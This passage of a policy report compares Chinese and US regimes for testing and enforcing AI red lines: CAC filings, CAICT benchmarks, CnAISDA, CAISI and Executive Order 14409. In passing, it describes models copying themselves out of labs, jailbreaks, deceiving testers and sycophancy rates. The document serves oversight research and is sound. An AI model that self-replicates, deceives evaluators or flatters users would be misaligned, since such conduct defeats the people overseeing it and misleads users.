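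To make a filing, the company first assesses itself. It writes a security report using a CAC template and submits it with its business licence, the identity documents of the people responsible and details of the product. For a large model, it adds its service agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions it used. The 2025 standard GB/T 45654 is the usual benchmark for these tests. The company may also commission an outside assessor.

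The local CAC office then reviews the application. Pi and colleagues describe repeated consultations and in-person testing at this stage, and found no explicit legal basis for it. It is probably the most demanding stage, since officials can ask for changes and question the model again. If officials used only the company's own questions, they would mainly learn whether the company had reported its results honestly. They have to add their own questions to learn how the model handles something unfamiliar.

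The filing is completed only at the national level, where the CAC gives the service a filing number and publishes its name in a periodic notice. The technical documents stay confidential, so outsiders can learn that a service passed but not how well it did. Pi and colleagues also doubt whether the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions.

By 31 October 2026 the CAC had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services, including 133 in September and October, and local offices had registered another 955 applications. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 filings at the end of 2025, including 446 from that year. The average has therefore risen from about 37 filings a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in 2026.

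The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision, and the CAC's notice does not include waiting times. A company therefore has no official figure to plan a launch around.

Few of these services are based on a new frontier model. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* reported that companies in the capital had developed 92 of their registered models themselves and fine-tuned the other 109 from models that were already registered. If the CAC wanted to add expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, it could limit them to a small part of the list.

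The CAC also keeps an older register, which covers algorithms rather than whole services. It created this register for recommendation algorithms in 2022 and later extended it to generative AI. The register held 5,822 entries in November 2025, so news reports that confuse the two can make the number of approved models look several times larger than it is.

### Why the filing works as a licence

The written rules distinguish a filing from a permit. Article 17 only requires providers to carry out "formalities", and Article 23 deals separately with services that need an administrative permit under other laws. Someone who read only these articles might conclude that a company could file its documents and launch the next day.

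In practice the company has to wait, because regulators can withhold the number and a public service can't lawfully operate without it. Pi and colleagues call the system pre-market approval. They say a company that doesn't file may face a blocked launch, a forced takedown, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the people responsible. The filing therefore meets both conditions for a licence.

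Other companies help the CAC enforce its rules. Some app stores have removed apps that did not comply and now ask for an algorithm registration number before listing new ones. The CAC also requires every live application to prominently display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number, so rivals and customers can easily notice and report a missing number.

Foreign companies that want Chinese customers go through the same procedure. According to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), a filing completed in November 2026 extended Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops.

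Updates are a weak point because providers have ten working days to report changes to the information they filed. That delay is harmless for a new business address, but if a developer treats a more capable version of its model as an ordinary change, the public could be using that version before the regulator learns of it.

Some local governments reward successful filings. Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, which gives companies there a financial reason to file. The city also has a reason to want more approvals.

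### Refusals and penalties

The CAC names the services it has approved but not the ones it has rejected, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate or check whether it has ever refused a model for anything other than its content. A company whose application stalls may also keep revising it, in which case there is no refusal to record.

Penalties are a little more visible. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that the CAC may take down public services that have not been filed during enforcement sweeps, particularly if they have many users or produce illegal content. The only case it names is Alien Chat, a chat service whose founder faces criminal prosecution because the AI generated pornographic content.

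The Alien Chat case shows that people who run an AI service in China can face personal consequences, a stronger deterrent than most AI laws offer. But the case was based on the service's content, so it gives little indication of how the authorities would treat a company whose model could plan a cyberattack but never produced anything obscene.

In early 2026 the authorities acted against OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that had spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that central regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns. The national computer emergency response centre warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. The restrictions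 applied to institutions the state already controls, and they limited who could run the software rather than who could publish it.

### What the reviewers look for

The CAC's review does not require a test for self-replication or for weapons uplift, the extra help a model gives someone who wants to build a weapon. Article 4 lists what a service must avoid, including subversion, terrorism, discrimination, unfair competition and violations of privacy. The 31 risks in GB/T 45654 fall into similar categories.

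TC260 had once gone a little further, in its technical document of February 2024. Zhang and colleagues point out that the document told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, and named self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. The committee did not turn this advice into a test with a pass mark.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding two conditions to the existing filing procedure. The CAC would grant a filing only if the developer had passed tests for dangerous capabilities and adopted a frontier safety policy, which sets out in advance the precautions the company will take when a model reaches a given level of capability. Developers could run the Shanghai AI Laboratory's frontier risk tests and report the results.

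The proposal is attractive because the hardest part is already in place. Many governments would need a new law to make a release wait for a safety test, whereas the CAC already makes public services wait and would mainly need to change what it asks for. The proposal acknowledges that the company would still be auditing itself and might underreport what it found. If the tests stayed tied to the filing, they would also apply only to services that must file.

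### Internal models and services for businesses

A developer that trains a frontier model and uses it only internally does not need to file anything under the Interim Measures. This exemption made sense in 2023, when the main worry was what a chatbot might tell millions of people. It leaves a gap in enforcing the replication red line, because a model can copy itself out of a laboratory before the developer offers it to anyone.

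The rules are less clear for services provided to businesses. Article 2 appears to exempt a bank that runs a model for its own employees, but the company that supplies the model may still have to file an algorithm. Pi and colleagues found that about 20% of the entries in the algorithm register belonged to companies that provide generative AI as technical support to business clients. Algorithm filing is standardised and entirely online, so it lacks the repeated in-person testing that a large model for the public goes through.

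The CAC also tends to supervise services more closely as their audience grows. According to Chambers, AI companions that imitate human beings need a CAC security assessment once they reach certain thresholds, such as one million registered users. But a group that wants help with a pathogen needs only one account, and could get that help from a service with few users.

### DeepSeek's chatbot and DeepSeek's weights

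DeepSeek offers its models both as a chatbot and as open weights. It first appeared in the algorithm register in the June 2024 batch, seven months before its public breakthrough. Its chatbot was on the CAC's list of generative AI services by 31 March 2025, according to CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025). If the chatbot broke the rules, the CAC could order corrections or suspend the service, and app stores could remove the app. DeepSeek runs the chatbot on servers it controls, so an order to the company would be enough to change or suspend the service.

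DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and anyone could download them. The Interim Measures regulate providing services, and a file of weights generates no content until somebody runs it. On the most natural reading, DeepSeek needed the filing for its chatbot but not for uploading the weights. According to Zhang and colleagues, scholars writing in *Science* with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba count exemptions for open source among the main features of Chinese policy.

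The rules apply again once someone in China offers the downloaded model to the public. A start-up that fine-tunes R1 and builds a chatbot on it needs its own filing, and Article 7 requires it to use a foundation model from a lawful source. But a user who runs the same weights on a private computer needs no filing, and neither does a company in Brazil that serves only Brazilian customers.

DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack capabilities but did not publish the results. If those tests had shown dangerous capabilities, the Interim Measures would not have required the company to withhold the weights, though the CAC could still have asked it to.

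The CAC's answers to the four questions from the first section therefore depend on how a developer makes a model available.

| Form of release | Can the CAC compel access? | Does it act before release? | Can it forbid or reverse the release? | What is the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service for the Chinese public | Yes, through inspections under Article 19 | Yes | Yes, it can withhold the filing or suspend the service | Fines, suspension and, for crimes, prosecution |
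| Service for businesses only | Partly; suppliers may have to file their algorithms | Only with a lighter check | Unclear | Depends on whether the rules apply |
| Weights for download | No clear duty to cooperate | No | It can stop public services in China that use them, but cannot recall copies | None for the upload itself |
| Internal use | No | No | No | None |

The table covers only the Interim Measures. Other laws on data, state secrets or crime may give the authorities grounds to enter a laboratory, but they do not limit a model's capabilities.

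### Can the state stop a company anyway?

Zhang Linghan, the law professor who helped draft GB/T 45654, discussed China's frontier AI rules in an interview with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, summarises the interview. According to Zhang, the rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but rely largely on researchers' own ethics and on "timely reporting to the government".

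The duty to report under the Interim Measures is narrow. Article 14 requires providers to tell the authorities when they discover illegal content or illegal use of their service. It does not mention an engineer who discovers during training that a model can copy itself, so whether the government hears of that would depend largely on the engineer and the employer.

Written rules may matter less in China, because the state can stop any company informally. Officials can phone a chief executive, hold up a subsidy or delay an unrelated permit. The state also invests in many AI companies, and sells to and buys from others. Regulators make every large public model undergo local tests without an explicit legal basis. The authorities can also intervene quickly in deals. In spring 2026 the office for foreign investment security reviews blocked a foreign purchase of the Chinese agent company Manus and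 ordered the parties to unwind it, according to PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

I find the objection convincing as far as the state's power goes.

The Chinese government could very probably stop any domestic developer it wanted to. But the Manus decision used a formal review and concerned who would own the company, not what its product could do. In that case and with OpenClaw, the authorities were reacting to something already public. A dangerous capability in a laboratory isn't public, so officials can't act on it until somebody tests for it and tells them. For that they rely on the researchers on whom Zhang Linghan says the system depends.

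Informal power is also a weak basis for promises to other countries, because an official's phone call follows no published criterion and a foreign government could not check whether it took place.

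## CAICT and CnAISDA: who tests in China and what follows from a result

CAICT tests AI models for dangers more regularly than any other body in China. It examines models and security products several times a year and issues certificates. CnAISDA, which represents China among the world's AI safety institutes, does no testing of its own. Neither body can keep a model off the market. CAICT rated two models high risk in 2025, but no regulator appears to have acted on the rating.

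### CAICT's ministry and its industry alliance

CAICT belongs to MIIT, the ministry in charge of developing Chinese industry. The CAC runs the filing system, so a developer could lose its filing over a bad CAICT test result only if someone passed the result to the CAC, and no rule appears to require anyone to do so.

CAICT recruits companies for its tests with the help of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium that MIIT guides. CAICT and the alliance are so close that AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the alliance as part of CAICT. According to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*, those at the plenary in Beijing on 3 February 2026 included the former MIIT vice minister who chairs the alliance's strategic committee, a deputy director-general from the ministry, and CAICT's president, Yu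 Xiaohui.

These ties help CAICT get companies to take part even though it can't force them to. But CAICT also depends on the goodwill of the companies it grades, because few might take part again if its results embarrassed them.

CAICT also drafted an industry standard on managing AI risks, YD/T 7173-2026, with 22 universities, institutes and companies. MIIT approved it in July 2026, and it took effect on 1 November. Developers and users of AI systems have to grade each risk they identify as severe, high, medium or low (宋, 2026, *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*). A risk is low if it could cause a small financial loss or some damage to an organisation's reputation, and severe if it could halt the organisation's key business, leak its key data or ruin its reputation.

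The standard measures these examples by the damage to organisations. That suits a bank that installs a chatbot, but it is poorly suited to the weapons red line, since a model that helps a stranger design a pathogen may not harm the company that runs it. The standard also divides unacceptable risks into major, moderate and general ones, whereas a red line has no grades. The standard is voluntary, but it calls for independent verification of how a system operates and what it produces. CAICT plans to try out the standard in finance and healthcare.

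### From a call for entries to a certificate

CAICT released the first results of its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024, a month after the scientists in Beijing published their red lines. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the first edition included topics called "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". At least the first resembles the Beijing red line on power seeking, but a model that expresses no wish for power may still be able to acquire it.

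Other Chinese benchmarks have been less durable. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, checked three Chinese benchmarks in *Abandoned?* (2025) and found that only CAICT's had regular updates. Ding also thought its scope had shrunk, because its update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Ding withdrew this criticism after finding CAICT's detailed tests of models that write code.

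CAICT starts each round of testing with a public call for entries. For the first round of 2026, it invited Chinese companies to register, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards.

| Category | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Internal safety of AI | Safety and security of models that write code |
| AI platforms | Trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models |
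| AI applications | Safety and security of AI smartphones |
| AI used for security | Automation of security work by AI agents |
| AI infrastructure | "AI coding autonomy rate" |

The range is wide partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. If a product passed a CAICT *anquan* test, the word alone doesn't show whether the testers looked for leaked passwords or for dangerous knowledge. Most of the categories concern what people build around a model or do with it, and none of the examples is a test for self-replication or help with weapons.

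In its category on AI used for security, CAICT treats skill at automating security work as an achievement. It is one for a company that defends networks, but much of the same skill would be useful to an attacker. To enforce the red line on cyberattacks, a tester would have to set a threshold above which a score counts against a model.

Companies use the certificates in their advertising. 中华网's *数美科技通过中国信通院多模态大模型安全审核能力评测* (2026), a press release for the security company Shumei, announces that its "AI guardrail" passed in CAICT's second batch of 2026 and earned an "excellent" certificate. A guardrail is a filter that screens what goes into a model and what comes out. CAICT tested six abilities:

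- moderating text, images, audio and video, including harmless-looking items that break the rules in combination
- giving safe answers to sensitive questions
- blocking attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions
- labelling generated content and tracing it
- passing difficult cases to human reviewers
- letting a company adjust its own safety rules

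Shumei concludes that its guardrail has reached a national-level standard and recommends it to companies choosing one. The certificate is useful for that choice, but it does not describe the model behind the guardrail, and anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave the guardrail out.

Voluntary entry also biases the public record. A company that expects a poor grade can stay away, and one that gets a poor grade has no reason to announce it. A certificate shows that a product did well, but a missing certificate may mean that the product failed, that its maker never entered it, or that the maker saw no marketing value in the result.

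### Fifteen models in July 2025

In July 2025 CAICT published its evaluation of 15 coding models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as a "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

A coding model may write software with security flaws that the user doesn't notice, or it may write malicious software for someone who asks for it. Only the second problem comes close to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. Even then, a high rating on CAICT's scale would not establish that a model had crossed the line, because the scale was not designed to measure that.

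ChinAI found that CAICT had anonymised most of its reported results. Readers can learn which three companies were involved and how the grades were distributed, but usually not which model got which grade. Anonymity presumably makes it easier to persuade companies to take part, but it also removes most of the commercial pressure that a bad result could create, because a bank looking for a coding assistant usually cannot tell which models were graded high-risk.

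Neither of the two high-risk models appears to have been restricted, withdrawn or retested as a result. CAICT had no authority to order any of this, and no rule made a high rating grounds for suspension. The CAC could have suspended a hosted version if the tests had revealed a breach of the Interim Measures. But the Measures mostly cover content, so a model that is good at writing attack code might not break them. All three companies publish weights for many of their models, and no order could have recalled weights that were already published.

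CAICT has found other weaknesses. With Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, it examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes out before it answers. About 6% of these passages touched on sensitive categories, which the testers called a new type of content security risk. Reading a model's reasoning could also help detect attempts to deceive a tester, but the 6% figure covers only sensitive content. For another Chinese reasoning model from 2025, which CAICT did not name, the rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to coax the model into misbehaving.

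In the foreword to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), CAICT acknowledges that AI is harder to test than older network and data systems and that defences are still exploratory.

### What CAICT published in 2026

No full list of entrants and grades from the June and July 2026 round appears to have been published by early December. The public has mainly seen certificates that companies chose to advertise and summary figures from the benchmark, which CAICT still updates separately.

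CAICT's latest figures concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should not. CAICT tested whether 26 models kept to the facts and to their own judgement. The average sycophancy rate was 9.4% and the highest was 25.5%, according to 新浪网's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026). Fourteen models were above 10%, 11 were below 5%, and one was in between, so the models fall into two fairly distinct groups. A buyer would want to know which group a model is in, but the summary did not name any models.

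CAICT based the test partly on the 2026 version of an AI safety evaluation framework for MIIT's sector. A common framework could eventually make results from different laboratories easier to compare. But sycophancy is only distantly related to the red lines, since a model that never gives in to mistaken users could still copy itself to a rented server.

### Rival testers

On 13 July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which is under MIIT like CAICT, began work on its own benchmark. It invited companies and experts to help and gave them until the next day to apply. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the centre considered existing frameworks inadequate for complex safety problems and wanted a standardised platform to help companies comply. CAICT's benchmark was then more than two years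 old.

The new benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The centre plans to combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system many unusual inputs to find failures. The benchmark will include 31 risks in five categories, as GB/T 45654 does, so the centre probably intends to test against TC260's list. If so, the benchmark will not test for self-replication either.

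The police also have a laboratory, the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which certifies guardrails against a 2026 specification. 中华网's *权威认可！启明星辰集团AI安全网关获大模型安全防护围栏产品（增强级）认证* (2026), a press release for the security company Venustech, announces that the company's product was among the first to pass at the enhanced level. Because Shumei's certificate comes from CAICT, a customer would have to compare the two test programmes to know whether its guardrail or Venustech's is better.

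Several testers can be better than one, because a developer would have trouble blaming a faulty test if two laboratories with different methods both found that its model could plan a cyberattack. But China has no general rule on whose result counts when testers disagree. If CAICT rated a model high risk for its coding abilities, and the other MIIT centre then gave it a good score on 31 mostly content-related risks, the company could advertise the good score and leave out the bad rating.

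A regulator could settle this by naming the laboratories whose results it accepts and deciding what happens if one of them reports a failure. Until then, new benchmarks will provide more information but won't have any authority. Li Yangchun's plan to have third parties verify companies' own assessments might eventually lead to such a list. In the CCTV News report that 央广网 reprinted, Li also called for tests that change as the technology develops, with emergency tests where needed, but did not name any laboratories.

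### What developers promised and what they publish

In December 2024, AIIA also released safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The commitments closely follow the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024, in which developers pledged to write safety frameworks with concrete risk thresholds that would trigger precautions. Zhipu was the only Chinese company that had signed the Seoul version at the time; 01.AI and MiniMax joined in early 2025.

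Companies renewed the domestic promises under CnAISDA's name at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The new text put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek did not sign it. Neither these promises nor the Seoul commitments carry a penalty for companies that break them. AI Frontiers reported in autumn 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

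Outsiders can check whether companies publish safety results. The American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, as China Economic Review reported in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The firm found published safety results for the specific model in 31 cases (3.6%). Nine models (1.1%) had results available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

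These figures are a poor guide to how carefully Chinese companies test their newest models. They count publications, and companies may have run many more tests in private. The CAC reviews public chatbots, for instance, but the documents remain confidential. CAICT's anonymised grades would presumably not count either, because nobody outside can match them to a model. The percentage is also lower because the period covered includes years when few developers anywhere published such results.

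The count is more informative about outside oversight. On launch day, customers, independent researchers and foreign governments had no published result for 848 of the 857 releases.

### How CnAISDA came about

CnAISDA grew out of contacts between Chinese and foreign scientists. China attended the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where the British and American governments announced the first two AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces what followed. Several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference in June 2024 were enthusiastic about a Chinese counterpart to these institutes. In July the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting on long-term economic policy, set the goal of creating a supervision system for AI safety.

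For some months it was unclear who would represent China. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai founded institutions, and websites appeared supposedly belonging to a Chinese safety institute. In September 2024 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a slide at the United Nations with the name of a national research network. CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. DigiChina saw CnAISDA as a bid for a place in international AI safety discussions, since the international network of safety institutes had started without China.

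The document CnAISDA presented in Paris calls for scientific consensus on red lines and for early warning thresholds for systems that could endanger humanity. The Chinese text also asks that the international community have the means to stem the distribution and operation of dangerous models. This wording is nearly the same as that of the 2024 Beijing statement, perhaps because Andrew Yao and Fu Ying had a part in both. Neither CnAISDA nor the Beijing scientists described these means.

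### The members and the hub at Tsinghua

The founding institutions include Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). CCID, another organisation under MIIT, has little connection with AI safety, but it provides support services to more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may do the same for CnAISDA, or represent the development side of the network.

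Tsinghua is the centre of the network, and CnAISDA's address and telephone number are there. Yao teaches there, as does Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, the State Council. Fu Ying, who announced the launch in Paris, heads a security studies centre at Tsinghua. Other prominent figures in CnAISDA include Wei Kai of CAICT and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who also leads TC260's working group on AI security.

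In 2026 CnAISDA still worked mainly through meetings. On 18 July it organised a closed evening workshop on evaluation, standards and cooperation during the World AI Conference. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), more than 70 people attended, including science officials from foreign embassies and conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India.

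Yao presented Tsinghua's recent work on automated tests of frontier models and named misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which runs its own frontier-risk tests, presented a framework for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is. Participants also discussed mutual recognition of standards and the proper role of safety institutes. The organisers announced no joint test or agreement.

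### Whether CnAISDA is a safety institute

Fu Ying called CnAISDA China's equivalent of other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues accept the comparison with some reservations. They define such institutes broadly, as government-backed organisations responsible for reducing AI risks, and point out that Canada and France also built theirs from existing institutions. On this view, a network is a normal design, and in China it lets the government avoid choosing a winner among competing institutions.

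CnAISDA's concerns are also closer to those of the earliest institutes. It discusses catastrophic risks, whereas France and India did not mention losing control over advanced AI when they announced their institutes in January 2025.

In 2025 CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, whereas Britain's institute started with over 100 full-time employees and £50 million a year. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. Someone who considers testing essential to a safety institute could fairly say that CnAISDA displays its members' work to foreigners but adds nothing to it.

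The government's role in CnAISDA is unclear. Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful planning agency, publicly confirmed this. By July 2026 the organisers were describing CnAISDA as "representing China". Official backing gives it standing to speak at a conference, but does not oblige developers to respond to its requests.

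Much of the dispute is about the word "institute". Singer, Elmgren and Guest themselves concluded in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA was "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". A sceptic would say nearly the same, and this is the conclusion that matters for enforcing red lines. The three are more hopeful about CnAISDA's influence, because it gives people who worry about catastrophic risks a recognised position to advise the government from.

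### What CnAISDA would need to enforce anything

CnAISDA would first need a law or regulation that makes developers submit frontier models for testing, specifies who decides after a failed test, and sets a penalty for releasing the model anyway. A quicker option would be to adopt the proposal by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues to add safety tests to the CAC's filing procedure, with CnAISDA as the tester. The CAC would then make the decision, and CnAISDA would remain an advisory body. Its advice would have consequences, but only for services that have to file.

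In theory, staff would be the easiest gap to fill, because CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already employ people who test models and could lend them to a joint team. But BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also develop models, so they might have to judge a competitor. A joint team would need either employees who answered only to CnAISDA or a rule that kept lent staff off cases in which their own institution had an interest.

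Access is harder to arrange, because testers need a version of the model without safeguards and developers will be reluctant to hand over the weights of a closed model, which are their most valuable property. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong wants scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to work out how independent testers could check a model without exposing its weights or trade secrets. One answer would be to test on the developer's machines, provided the testers could confirm that they had the same model the company was about to release.

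An American laboratory might hesitate to share a test method with a network that includes BAAI, because the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in March 2025. The listing restricts technology transfers to BAAI. It doesn't forbid every conversation, but it's unclear which technical discussions it allows.

### Which regulator could act on their advice

As things stand, both bodies are advisory, with the following answers to the four questions about any enforcer.

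| Question | CAICT | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Can it compel access to a model? | No. Companies volunteer, though CAICT can download open weights like anyone else | No |
| Does it act before release? | Only if a developer submits an unreleased model | No. It does not test models |
| Can it forbid or reverse a release? | No | No |
| What is the penalty for disobedience? | None. A company may have to do without a certificate | None |

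The CAC is the regulator best placed to act on findings from CAICT or CnAISDA, since it can withhold a filing or have a public service suspended. MIIT can approve CAICT's standards and could press companies informally. Neither regulator has to follow the two bodies' advice.

The people involved could still put together an enforceable test fairly quickly, because the institutions it needs already exist. If the scientists in CnAISDA agreed on a criterion for self-replication, Zhou Bowen's working group at TC260 could turn it into a draft standard, and CAICT could run the test. The CAC, the only one of these bodies that could make a developer wait for the result, could ask for it before completing a filing.

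## The United States: what CAISI tests and what the Commerce Department can stop

The US Commerce Department contains both CAISI, the government's main AI testing unit, and the office that administers export controls, which require a licence before certain goods or technology can go to foreigners. CAISI works by agreement with developers and cannot delay a release. Export controls can, at least for a while. In June 2026 the department used them to take two Anthropic models off the market within hours. The legal basis was doubtful, and CAISI's own tests seem to have had little influence on the decision.

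### What CAISI may do

The Biden administration set CAISI up as the US AI Safety Institute. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that when the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as a place to find out whether a model is safe, but added that "we're not going to regulate it". The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the White House now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

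NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out CAISI's mandate. CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign models and helps companies write voluntary standards. It must also guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, so it would be an odd negotiator for a binding international test.

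The Beijing red lines on weapons and cyberattacks largely fall within this mandate. The mandate's examples don't include self-replication, but they are introduced with "such as", so CAISI could test for it too. CAISI is also working on how to measure uplift, and NIST is taking comments on draft measurement practices until 22 February 2027. A good method would make the weapons red line easier to apply, but someone would still have to decide how much uplift to allow.

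CAISI gets access to American models through agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let it examine major new models before and after release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI have since made agreements too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

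No statute sets out CAISI's duties. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally obliged to listen to it. The White House can also reorganise CAISI at will. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was running the centre as acting director.

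CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress, and a loan from a government technology fund raised its budget to about $15 million in 2026. It has good people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work on language models at OpenAI. But a unit of this size will struggle to test every important model thoroughly in the few weeks before its release.

CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the government, to support the evaluation of AI systems during procurement. A bad result could presumably cost a developer some government sales, but it would not affect sales to anyone else.

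### The halt to its public reports

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. CAISI was to continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report.

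The instruction is not public, but later events support the report. On 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish again. His office reproduced the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). In August, members of Congress were asking about the missing reports, and in November the Associated Press found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

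But the halt was only partial. On 17 July NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and the centre has continued to issue guidance on testing methods. The main loss seems to be public results on American models, the ones CAISI can examine before release. If CAISI found that such a model could help someone build a chemical weapon, outsiders would now learn of it only if the developer or another tester disclosed it.

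CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others expect the arrangement to bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since working closely with the president gives an adviser more influence but less freedom to publish.

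### Executive Order 14409

The executive order behind the pause, number 14409, gave the leading role in testing to the intelligence and security agencies. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models". NIST, CAISI's parent, only has to be consulted, through the commerce secretary.

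The order also calls for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because the partners get the model first. An earlier draft reportedly provided for 90 days instead of 30.

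The order expressly states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without citing an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress.

The order covers only the first two of the four steps in enforcing a red line, and only for cyber capabilities. The NSA sets a threshold, and the government tests models against it. The order sets no threshold for biological weapons or self-replication. It also does not say what happens if the tests reveal something alarming, since covered status leads only to an invitation to share the model.

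The administration met its deadline for the framework. On 3 August the White House said it had completed the document, and an official told reporters that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House did not release the text, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

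In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), but the administration has still not done so. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists what this leaves unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters to the UK AISI, which also tests American models before release.

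Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of a hacking test could help a developer train for it or give attackers ideas, but that does not explain why the government should withhold the procedure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and government agencies would still make the final decision.

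### How two models went offline

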